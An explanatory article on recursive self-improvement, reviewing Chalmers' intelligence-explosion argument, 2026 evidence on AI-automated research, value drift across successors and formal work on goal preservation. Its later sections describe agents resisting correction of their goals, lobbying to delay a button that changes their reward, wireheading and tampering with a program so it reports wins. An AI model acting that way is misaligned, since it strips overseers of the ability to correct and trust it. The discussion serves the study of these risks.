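# Can AI systems that design their successors be controlled or predicted?

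## What does it mean for an AI system to design its successor, and how far has this gone?

A successor is an AI system that an earlier AI system designed, trained or substantially helped to build. Scientists have discussed such systems since the 1960s, for a long time only as a thought experiment. AI companies now use their current models to write much of the software and run some of the experiments used to develop the next models. The process is usually called recursive self-improvement when AI systems improve the means of making later AI systems, so that gains lead to further gains. The worry is that if each generation of AI systems shapes the next, people may lose the ability to set the goals of later generations or predict what they will do.

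### Good's argument and Chalmers' version of it

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He reasoned that such a machine could therefore design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind.

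In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out a step that Good covered only briefly. Suppose that people build a machine more intelligent than any human, and that skill at designing machines goes with intelligence. The machine can then design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed this machine, its best design must be more intelligent than it is. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so if every machine does what it is capable of, each will design one more intelligent than itself.

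Chalmers then turned the idea into an argument with premises that an opponent can pick out and deny. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The premises run roughly as follows:

1. AI will exist before long.
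2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he intended both as cautious figures. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban, or a lack of will, which Chalmers calls a motivational defeater. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machines are conscious. It does require that intelligence can be compared across very different systems, which Chalmers assumes for simplicity.

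The argument depends most on premise 3, as an example from Chalmers shows. A machine takes two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every later machine does the same. By an outside clock, the steps take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics would stop this at some point. The constant 10% gain is more doubtful. At that rate, 25 generations multiply the starting level of intelligence almost elevenfold. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the one before it, even infinitely many generations add only about 21% in total. Good's reasoning shows at most that each machine can improve on the last, not by how much, so we need evidence to tell whether gains shrink from one generation to the next.

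All three premises concern ability rather than what the machines would aim at, so a reader can accept the whole argument and still be optimistic or pessimistic about control.

### How one model gets into the next

Today's language models consist mostly of weights, a huge collection of numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. Developers run a program that has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous amount of text (the training data) and slightly adjusts the weights after each error to improve the predictions. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in a training environment, such as a programming problem with a way to check the solution. A grader, which may be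 a program, a person or another AI model, scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Before release, developers test the model's abilities and safety.

A model's values, in the broad sense of the goals and preferences that guide its choices, come from the data, tasks and scores used to train it, rather than being written in line by line. An AI system that works on any stage of this process can therefore determine part of what its successor will be.

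Code is the most familiar of these. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes how Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, built a small chatbot and spent months cutting its training time to just over two hours. In March 2026 he gave the job to an AI agent called Autoresearch, which cut the time to one hour and 48 minutes in two days, and to one hour and 39 minutes five days later. The agent had picked better starting values and widened the span of text the model attends to. Karpathy didn't think the changes were especially novel, but he had missed them.

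Coming up with research ideas is a more advanced task than tuning. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for new algorithms, found a better way to multiply matrices, which sped up the training of Google's Gemini model by 1%. It also proposed a change in how Google spreads work across its data centres, which saved 0.7% of the company's computing power.

Gains of this sort mainly make the next model cheaper or quicker to produce. An earlier model influences a later one's values more directly when it writes synthetic data (text for the later model to learn from), builds the training environments, or does the grading. A grader with a slight bias toward confident answers will reward confidence thousands of times, and the new model will probably end up more confident than anyone intended. These routes can also be combined. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, describes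 RSI Arena, an October 2026 experiment in which researchers gave ten AI agents a base model and a budget for experiments. All ten turned the base model into a working assistant. The best result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose assistant closed a median 76% of the gap to a reference model that had already been trained as an assistant.

An AI system might also change a model's weights directly, without training. In a weekly news roundup in November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi wrote that OpenAI's Astra can do this usefully. The public evidence for this is much thinner than for code or grading. If the claim holds up, it matters for oversight, because people can read a training set or a grading rule but cannot read a list of changed weights in the same way.

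An AI system that helps build its successor can pass on flaws as well as improvements. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that its models could replicate flaws in future models. The company described such flaws as "difficult to detect or remediate", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND Corporation paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that research agents inside a laboratory have an insider's access to its code, data and models. An outsider who took over such an agent could subtly influence future systems.

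In nearly all of these cases an AI system works on a separate system. It could instead change itself, by rewriting its own software or adjusting its own weights while it runs. A system that changes itself leaves no earlier version for comparison unless somebody has kept a copy, and the change may take effect in the middle of a job. With a separate successor, people can test the new system, compare it with the old one and discard it before it has done any work. A model that edits a copy of its own weights is an intermediate case, because the result is nearly the same model but people can still hold it back and inspect it.

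The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) blurs this distinction, as well as the one between AI that works without people and AI that helps them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* uses it, in an account of Anthropic's prospectus, for AI help so effective that it sharply speeds up development. When Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", he was describing researchers and models working together, which fits only the looser meaning.

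### Control and prediction

People have control over a successor if they can set what it aims at, check what it actually aims at, and correct it when the two differ. They have prediction if they can say beforehand what it will do. A chess program shows that either is possible without the other. Its author can make it play for a win or a draw, stop it mid-game and repair it afterwards, but cannot predict its next move against a strong opponent, because anyone who could do that would play as well as the program. If the program involves no randomness, an opponent who runs an identical copy with the same settings on a second computer can predict every reply but cannot change any of them.

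The author still predicts that the program will try to win and will follow the rules. Most hopes for controlling successors rest on such coarse predictions, which concern a system's aims and limits rather than its individual actions.

### The state of things in late 2026

Sarma and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. AI systems do automate significant parts of the research, but the laboratories do not report systematically on how much of the work AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. The conclusion also covers only disclosed systems, and companies use models internally that the public has never seen. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

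Most of the available figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published internally or externally in May 2026, up from a "low single-digits" percentage before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. The share of code Claude writes is a weaker guide to how much it decides, because an engineer may specify and review a program without writing any of it.

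Anthropic's figures on research are more relevant. The company counted Claude as having "led" under 1% of its measured research tasks in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to therandomarchivist. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led a task, and Anthropic acknowledged in its September post on the subject that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI reports that its agents ran for 3.1 working days for every working day of a human researcher in August, but running time does not measure results.

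The best outside check comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models without payment from the companies. Its staff spent about eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's own earlier estimates were somewhat lower, with a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for one recent model and about 1.7 times for another, and attributes the difference to METR's use of scores from unreleased models.

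Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Taken at face value, the numbers mean that AI increased the old pace by roughly 70% (0.8 × 0.9). Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, putting their productivity with the newest internal model at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. Researchers also told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

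The doubling is a tentative finding. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions that METR's team did not fully agree among themselves. Anthropic supplied the data and had the right to redact parts of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by arguing that the details might show other developers how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but readers still have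 to take METR's judgement on trust.

There is little evidence on whether gains will shrink, which is the question Chalmers' third premise depends on. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but its view had changed several times during the study and it had no confidence in the conclusion. Hindustan Times lists some limits on progress that seem likely to last for a while: new models still need more computing power than old ones, data centres take time to build, and paying customers compete with researchers for the same chips.

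Both companies also rate their models against danger thresholds they set themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with two models on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. OpenAI called Astra its first externally deployed model to meet the threshold, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so an internal model may have met it earlier. In one test, Astra rewrote the training process of a small language model and cut the training time by 42.87% on average, compared with 14.59% for Sol. This goes well beyond tuning but is still far from designing a frontier model.

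It is less clear whether Anthropic's models have crossed its threshold. The company had judged the risk from automated research to be low for the models it had in July. METR agreed about the risk in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR interpreted the November findings to mean that Anthropic had passed its line for "dramatic acceleration". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities of publicly available models are becoming harder to measure.

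In its amended share prospectus, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Companies list risks generously in prospectuses, so this is weak evidence about timing. According to UA.News, Anthropic also stated that it had found none of its current models to be past the threshold but was still evaluating the data, that it had not always noticed past accelerations immediately, and that it might miss a future one. It also does not currently expect to be able to safely use Claude to design new frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process.

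## Why might values change from one generation to the next?

Chalmers argues that people will not directly design AI++, so their best chance of influencing its values is through the much weaker systems at the start of the chain of successors. He thinks this is worth trying but not guaranteed to work. He assumes that AI systems can be usefully described as having values, but admits that AI+ may be too foreign for this.

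### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, Chalmers' reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. What happens in a world with AI++ may depend largely on what AI++ values.
2. People have some influence over the values of the first AI and AI+ systems.
3. The values of those systems may constrain the values of the systems they build. A system that values scientific progress will naturally build successors that value it too.
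4. People can strengthen this tendency by making the first systems value the creation of successors with the same values.
5. Other values may still override that one, and the work of creating or enhancing a system may have effects that nobody foresaw.
6. So good values in the first generation do not guarantee good values in AI++.
7. If a powerful AI+ or AI++ with the wrong values appears at any point, people can expect disaster by their own standards.

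Chalmers treats it as the default that values will persist from one generation to the next unless something interferes. He advises giving the first AI+ systems good values as reliably as possible, then leaving them to work out how to perpetuate those values. One ideal he mentions is provably friendly AI, which would come with a proof that it and all its successors will keep benign values, though he doubts that developers will first reach AI++ that way. He also suggests a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which early systems have a strong aversion to building successors, so that people have time to study them.

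### How a handover can go wrong

Suppose a system has exactly the values its makers wanted. It values human survival and building only successors that share its values. Then an emergency arises, such as an engineered disease, that only a more powerful successor could deal with. Getting the successor's values right would take months, but the system has only days. If it puts saving people above careful design, it will build the successor at once, with values that are only roughly right. This example illustrates Chalmers' crisis case. The wish to preserve values is one value among several, and others can outweigh it. Makers could rank it above everything else, but few would want a system that lets people die to avoid a design flaw.

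Milder pressure could have a similar effect. Chalmers notes that financial, intellectual and military competition may lead human developers to ignore constraints that slow them down. An AI system working for one of those developers would presumably face the same pressure to work quickly.

Values can also change when every system involved is trying to preserve its own. For example, a grader with a slight bias toward confident answers can unintentionally produce a confident successor. Chalmers says only that unforeseen consequences are always possible, which is hard to deny but not very informative. Researchers have since begun to measure which traits a model passes on to models it helps train.

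For systems produced by learning or evolution, the problem begins with the first system, because its makers do not directly control its final state. They can choose its starting state and its learning or evolutionary algorithm, and reward or select certain kinds of action. Rewarding an action produces a system disposed to act that way, but different values can lead to the same action. A coding agent that asks before deleting files may care about what the owner wants, or may only have learned to avoid a penalty. Both versions score the same until the agent meets a case where nobody would penalise it for not asking. Chalmers finds evolution especially worrying, because systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction are not particularly likely to defer to another species.

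Today's language models are learned systems, so this is the case that currently matters. An AI system that takes over part of their training can influence their values only indirectly, just as people could, and then has to find out what values its choices produced.

Chalmers expected firmer control when programmers write a system's values directly. For example, a system that follows decision theory has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The system picks the action with the highest expected number. Whoever writes the function sets the values, and a successor can receive an exact copy of the function.

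An exact copy of a system's values also preserves any mistakes in them, and Chalmers describes two that a careless designer could make. A system that values the fulfilment of human wishes might fulfil them by changing what people wish for. A system that directly values the things people value might compete with people for them. Either mistake might stay hidden in an early system that lacked the power to change people's wishes or outcompete them. The same values could therefore produce harmless behaviour in one generation and harmful behaviour in a later one.

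He expected considerable continuity of values in AI based on human brains, whether enhanced people or emulations, which are computer simulations detailed enough to behave as a particular person would. These systems would probably keep the basic values of their human sources, including the faults, which people at least understand well. Some values would still differ. An emulation that inherits a person's value of self-preservation may care more about the interests of emulations than that person did, and designers might adjust an emulation's values after setting it up.

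The self-preservation example shows that "the same value" can mean two things. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a blog post replying to the economist Robin Hanson, points out that two people who each value their own pleasure share a value, but neither benefits from sharing it. People who want AI to share their values usually want it to care about their welfare. If a successor copies its maker's concern for "my survival" word for word, it will value its own survival rather than its maker's.

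Chalmers thought it entirely possible that another method would produce smarter-than-human AI before brain emulation did. Today's language models learn from human writing but do not emulate any person's brain, so they offer little of the reassurance he drew from human-based AI.

### Whether intelligence itself changes values

In all these cases, values change through a compromise or an accident. They might also change simply because the successor is more intelligent than its maker. Whether that can happen depends on a question that the philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant disagreed about.

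On Hume's view, a system can have any ultimate goals, however intelligent and rational it is. Better reasoning may completely change its plans for achieving those goals, but gives it no reason to change the goals themselves. If Hume is right, values persist from one generation to the next unless something disturbs them, and designers who want continuity can focus on what might do so.

On Kant's view, some values are more rational than others. If more intelligent systems are also more rational, a sufficiently intelligent successor might reject its maker's values as irrational. Copying the values carefully would not prevent this, because the successor would revise them. People would find later systems harder to steer, but those systems' values might be better than the ones people tried to give them. Kant also held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers observes that if this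 is right, an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting superintelligence (AI++) would also be supermoral and presumably benign.

That optimistic conclusion holds only if several assumptions are all true. A system might be intelligent without being rational. Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, and a system could be very good at engineering or mathematics without having it. Intelligence could also constrain values without pushing them toward morality. Chalmers leans more toward Hume, though he says he cannot be certain. He adds that AI researchers tend to assume a design that separates goals from reasoning, and that such designs are certainly possible, at least in limited systems. It is not obvious to him that all AI systems will have that design, that people have it, or that it is an effective route to AI.

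Later debate has mostly concerned a narrower relative of Hume's view, which Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on which final goals it could have. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is a means to something else. The usual example of the thesis is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

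In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon objected that people who use the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI endangers humanity rely on two meanings of "intelligence". The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control refers to general intelligence, which covers everything that people can think about. The claim that intelligence can serve any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. Müller and Cannon argued that a system with superhuman general intelligence would also surpass people at ethical reasoning, and they saw no reason why it wouldn't consider whether making paperclips is worth a catastrophe.

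The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips might well consider whether another goal would be better and still keep its own. It would judge the alternatives by its current standard, the number of paperclips, and by that standard keeping the goal is nearly always best. He allows exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts a new goal. Häggström argues that if a machine gave up paperclips on discovering something worthier, this would only show that making paperclips had never been its final goal.

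Häggström concedes that this reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the dispute. The reasoning would fail if three contested claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. Even if they were, people might not like the result. In an example Häggström takes from Bostrom, the true morality is to maximise pleasure, so a superintelligence that acted on it would turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. A successor could therefore have better values than its makers and still do something they would consider catastrophic.

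Häggström then describes a middle position, which he credits to comments from Stuart Armstrong. An AI system's changing goal can be pictured as a path through the space of possible goals. If orthogonality holds, the path can come to rest almost anywhere. If every intelligent agent must find and obey the one true morality, it can come to rest in only one place. On the middle position, there are a moderate number of resting places, each of which draws in paths that start near it. Häggström has in mind one system that revises its own goal, but the picture fits a line of successors just as well. Designers could not make a chosen set of values last just by starting with it. They would have to find out which resting places are good and start the first generation near one. Paths might also never settle, in which case early choices could lose all influence. Nobody knows which of these possibilities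 is correct.

Greater intelligence might alter motives without revealing any moral truth. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) suggests that human thinking has a built-in commitment to a sharp division between self and world, which supports the fear of one's own extinction. An artificial mind without a biological past could overcome that commitment, and its motives would then be unlikely to resemble those of fiction's benevolent or ruthless machines. He argues that matter may be able to support sophisticated thought in only a limited number of ways, so possible minds are less varied than orthogonality suggests. Shanahan says he is widening the discussion rather than making a forecast. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers remarked that Shanahan's advanced beings happen to hold the Buddhist and Wittgensteinian views that Shanahan finds most attractive. He joked that, by the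 same reasoning, AI++ would certainly share his own view of the mind. Chalmers's point also applies to the Kantian hope, since people who expect smarter successors to have better values rarely expect those values to condemn their own.

### Would different values mean disaster?

Chalmers' claim about disaster also applies to machines that are not malicious. He says that if a system values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, humans could not expect to survive in the long run. If it values human life only as one case of conscious or intelligent life, humans' chances of survival are at best unclear.

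Neutrality is dangerous only when a neutral system's goals require something that people are using, such as space or energy, and the system is strong enough to take it. The outcome also depends on what the system is neutral about. If successors are neutral about poetry, the world may contain less of it than people would like. That would be a loss but hardly a disaster, and people could still write their own.

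Chalmers's claim depends on the system being powerful as much as on its values being wrong. Elsewhere in the 2010 paper, he considers a single AI+ that is strongly motivated to create more advanced systems, and notes that other AI+ systems may be able to control it if it was not the first. The same should hold for a single system with bad values. His claim is convincing for a system that nobody can check, but much less so for one of many systems with similar power.

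Robin Hanson goes further and denies that successors need to share human values at all. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson (2009) asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want a place where they could prosper without much fear of theft or violence, and would hardly choose it by checking surveys of its people's values. He argues that when machines far surpass people, the choice will be more like deciding where to retire, because people will have few skills to offer and will mostly need the machines to respect their property. If the machines keep the peace with people under the same law that they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on income from their property, though they might not understand the machines' purposes.

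If Hanson is right, people have less reason to fear a change of values. Each new generation of machines would have its own reason to keep a law that protects its members from one another, even if values shared with humans had been lost in an earlier handover. A commenter on the post asked why, if developers can build machines that value obeying the law, they cannot give them other good values as well. Hanson would have to answer that machines will obey mainly because they benefit from it. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* he notes that some people are already many times more powerful than others and still keep the law, because they fear what would follow if they broke the peace. He sees no more reason for machines to exterminate humanity than for people to exterminate retirees, as long as the machines gain power gradually and within the law.

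Chalmers replied in a 2010 footnote that an AI system much more powerful than people, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws. He added that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

Hanson (2012), in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, answered that the conflicts Chalmers describes are common between generations, since the old have always worried that the young will neglect them and abandon their customs. He proposed a familiar remedy, legal contracts through which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. In a comment on a different paper that year, reproduced in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he criticised "value totalitarians" who would hold back growth in ability until they had complete control over their descendants' values.

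In his 2012 reply, Chalmers raised two problems that come from the difference in power. People may have too little to offer a machine to make keeping its side of the contract worthwhile, and the machine may have little reason to respect the legal system that enforces it. He notes that invading societies did not reliably respect the existing laws of indigenous ones, even though both held broadly similar human values. Invaders often had elaborate property law of their own, which suggests that a powerful group can keep the peace among its members without extending it to outsiders. Chalmers concluded that even Hanson's approach needs machines whose values fall within a suitable range.

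In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson replied that Chalmers was assuming a sudden takeover by a single machine. People today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors, but conflict stayed manageable because generations alive at the same time had roughly comparable power. Hanson asked why each generation couldn't deal with its neighbours as before, even if the next 300 years contain as much change as the last 100,000. He granted that the familiar methods would probably fail if one machine with unpredictable values unexpectedly grew strong enough to take over the world.

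This narrows the disagreement to how large the power gap becomes between those who have to live together, and on that point the comparison with human generations is weaker than Hanson allows. Human ancestors mostly died before their remote descendants were born. If AI generations follow each other within months or years, the same living people may face systems many generations beyond the last ones they could bargain with as equals. Each machine generation might get on well with the next while humans fall steadily further behind. Hanson considers a similar case, in which a few people from each generation are preserved in plastic and revived over the next thousand generations, and asks whether that would make conflict unmanageable. Perhaps it wouldn't, but the revived people would depend entirely on a law that others had maintained for their own purposes. Retirees are also protected because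 most young people expect to be old one day, and humans would lack that protection.

### How likely is a change, and how large?

Chalmers' argument establishes that good values at the start do not guarantee good values at the end, since one possible way for a handover to fail is enough to rule out a guarantee, and he describes several. He does not estimate how often handovers fail, so the argument does not show that change is likely. If each handover independently had a 99% chance of preserving the values that matter, and no later generation repaired a failure, those values would have about a 78% chance of surviving 25 handovers. The chance would be about 97.5% at 99.9% per handover, and only about 7% at 90%. Chalmers' argument is compatible with all three figures. Real handovers would not be independent, because one flawed method could spoil many in a row. A more capable generation might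 also notice an earlier error and correct it.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates two claims about orthogonality that are easy to confuse. The first is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation. The second, much stronger claim is that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. Showing that a superintelligent paperclip maker could exist supports only the first claim. The values that successors get will depend on how their makers build them.

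Changes in values can also vary in size. A successor might give slightly more weight to speed than its maker did, or it might stop caring whether people live. Over many generations, small changes might cancel out or add up to a large one. Chalmers' argument is compatible with any of these outcomes.

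## Might AI systems keep their goals in their successors, or decline to build them?

Even if people cannot set the values of distant successors, the AI systems in between might limit how far those values drift. A system pursuing goals has a reason to give its successors the same goals. If it cannot be sure it can do this, it may have a reason not to build successors. Either tendency would make later generations easier to predict, but people might still dislike the result, because the system would also preserve any mistakes in its goals.

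### What could stop the chain of successors

Chalmers assumes that anyone able to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. He therefore divides defeaters into situational ones, in which circumstances get in the way, and motivational ones, in which the will is missing or somebody prevents the work. Either kind could arise before human-level AI exists, on the way to AI+, or between AI+ and AI++.

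The main situational defeaters are disasters and shortages. Chalmers could not exclude a global war, an accident with nanotechnology, or a disaster caused by AI systems themselves. He was less worried about shortages. Most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of energy or some other resource, but he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and he thought these systems would probably find ways to tap more.

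AI+ systems may lack the motivation to create successors, either because their designers made them disinclined to or because they are intelligent enough to realise that successors are not in their interest. Other AI+ systems may also prevent them from doing so. People could intervene earlier by legal, financial or military means, though Chalmers doubted that this would work indefinitely. When he discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power built AI+ first.

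Chalmers concluded, mainly by elimination, that motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. He thought that gains in design ability would probably lead to further gains and improve other abilities too, and that resources would last a long time. That left disasters and a lack of will. He said little about how likely an AI+ was to lack the will to build a successor, and he found it far from obvious that there would be any defeater at all.

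A single AI+ that is eager to build successors could keep the chain going unless, as Chalmers replies, earlier AI+ systems keep it under control. For that to work, the earlier systems must decline to build successors themselves, stop others from building them, and stay strong enough to keep doing so. Without such policing, the chain ends only if every system declines. If each of 20 systems independently had a 95% chance of declining, the chance that all 20 declined would be only about 36%.

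### Why a system would protect its goals

The best-known argument that AI systems would keep their goals comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). Omohundro used "drives" for tendencies that will appear in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is the drive to self-improve. Another is to preserve goals, because a system is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions pursue it too. Bostrom developed the idea into instrumental convergence, the thesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as survival and resources.

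Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give the same reason that Häggström later used against Müller and Cannon: a system that considers a new goal judges it by the goal it still has. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

The reasoning applies to successors as well as to future versions of the same system. A machine built to make paperclips will get few of them if it hands its factory to a machine built to make thumbtacks. But the argument also brings Omohundro's two drives into conflict. A more intelligent successor could achieve the original system's goal better, but only if it shares that goal. A system that doubts its successor will share the goal has to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss.

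A system also has to know what its goal is before it can keep it. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk version of Omohundro's argument, gives the example of a chess program whose makers also want it to play checkers. The program has to decide which game to play and how to weigh one against the other. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to want to clarify their goals in such cases. A system might settle the conflict differently from how its makers would, then pass on its own answer to its successors.

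### A worked example

Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it fails for two of the three types of agent they defined. At each step in their model, an agent takes an ordinary action and also selects a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) or a new utility function to govern the next step. Their agents modify themselves, but the mathematics is the same for an agent that hands over to a separate successor and then stops.

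Here is a small example. A machine sorts parcels, and each day its utility is the share that it sorts correctly, which is 80%. It has to hand over to one of two successors for the next ten days:

- The first successor has the same goal and also sorts 80% correctly.
- The second has an easier goal, because its utility function gives the top score of 1 whatever happens. It has no reason to sort carefully and gets 10% right by luck.

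The choice depends on how the machine evaluates the future:

| Type of agent | Whose utility function it uses | Whose policy it expects to act | Value of same-goal successor | Value of easy-goal successor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Its own | The successor's | 8 | 1 | Same goal |
| Hedonistic | The successor's | Makes no difference here | 8 | 10 | Easy goal |
| Ignorant | Its own | Its own | 8 | 8 | Either |

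The realistic agent predicts what each successor will do and scores it by the agent's current goal. Ten days at 0.8 beat ten days at 0.1, so it refuses the easy-goal successor. The hedonistic agent scores each future by the goal that will be in force at the time. The easy-goal successor will award itself 1 a day, for a total of 10, so the agent accepts it. The ignorant agent does not realise that the handover changes who acts. It expects its own sorting to continue in both cases, so it sees no difference and may pick the easy-goal successor by accident.

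In symbols, the realistic agent values an action at E[uₜ + γVₜ(πₜ₊₁)]. The first term is the utility of the next step under the agent's present utility function, uₜ. The second is the value, under the same function, of everything that follows once the new policy πₜ₊₁ takes over. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and E is the average over what the agent thinks may happen. The hedonistic agent uses later utility functions in place of uₜ, while the ignorant agent uses its present policy in place of πₜ₊₁. If γ is 0.9 and the successor runs forever, the weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the totals in the table stay the same.

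Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each type of agent. A hedonistic agent can do no better than switch to a utility function that always returns 1. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself. If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches. Hibbard had earlier proved that some optimal policy does not modify itself. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, which matters for safety because an agent might follow any of them. It also allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that does the same calculations faster.

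The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, but people who train a new model lack that knowledge. It also covers only changes to the utility function. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1. The realistic version of the agent declines to do so, because it would then win fewer games, but the theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program so that the program reports wins.

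Realistic agents also pose problems for their designers, and Everitt and colleagues list two. If the designers discover that they specified the goal wrongly, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. It will also have an incentive to turn off any learning that was meant to develop its goal as it found out more about their wishes.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated this resistance in a toy world where an agent runs a car factory. Corrigibility means not resisting authorised changes to one's goals. The agent can build ten cars per step and earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2, but the agent can lobby for a delay by building one fewer car in a step. When lobbying had no effect, the agent made petrol cars for six steps and then switched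 to electric ones. When each round of lobbying delayed the press by five steps, it lobbied every few steps and people never pressed the button during the run.

The effect of adjusting the rewards beforehand depended on the exact values. In a version with weaker lobbying, raising the reward for electric cars after the button press to 2 removed the agent's incentive to lobby, but at 2.5 it lobbied to have the button pressed sooner. Holtman's solution is an agent that calculates the balancing amount itself when people press the button. He proves that this agent has an incentive to build successors only if they also obey shutdown commands, a requirement that earlier designs had failed to meet. The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile universes", and Holtman warns that strong enough outside forces may break the safety features. The simulated agent also predicts its small world perfectly, so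 the results show the agent's incentives, not how a trained model behaves.

### When changing a goal pays

A system's current goals can give it good reasons to change them. Omohundro allowed for a few such cases, and Miller and colleagues expand on the one that involves other agents. They give three conditions that should cover most cases: the system expects that changing its utility function will serve the old one better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe the function.

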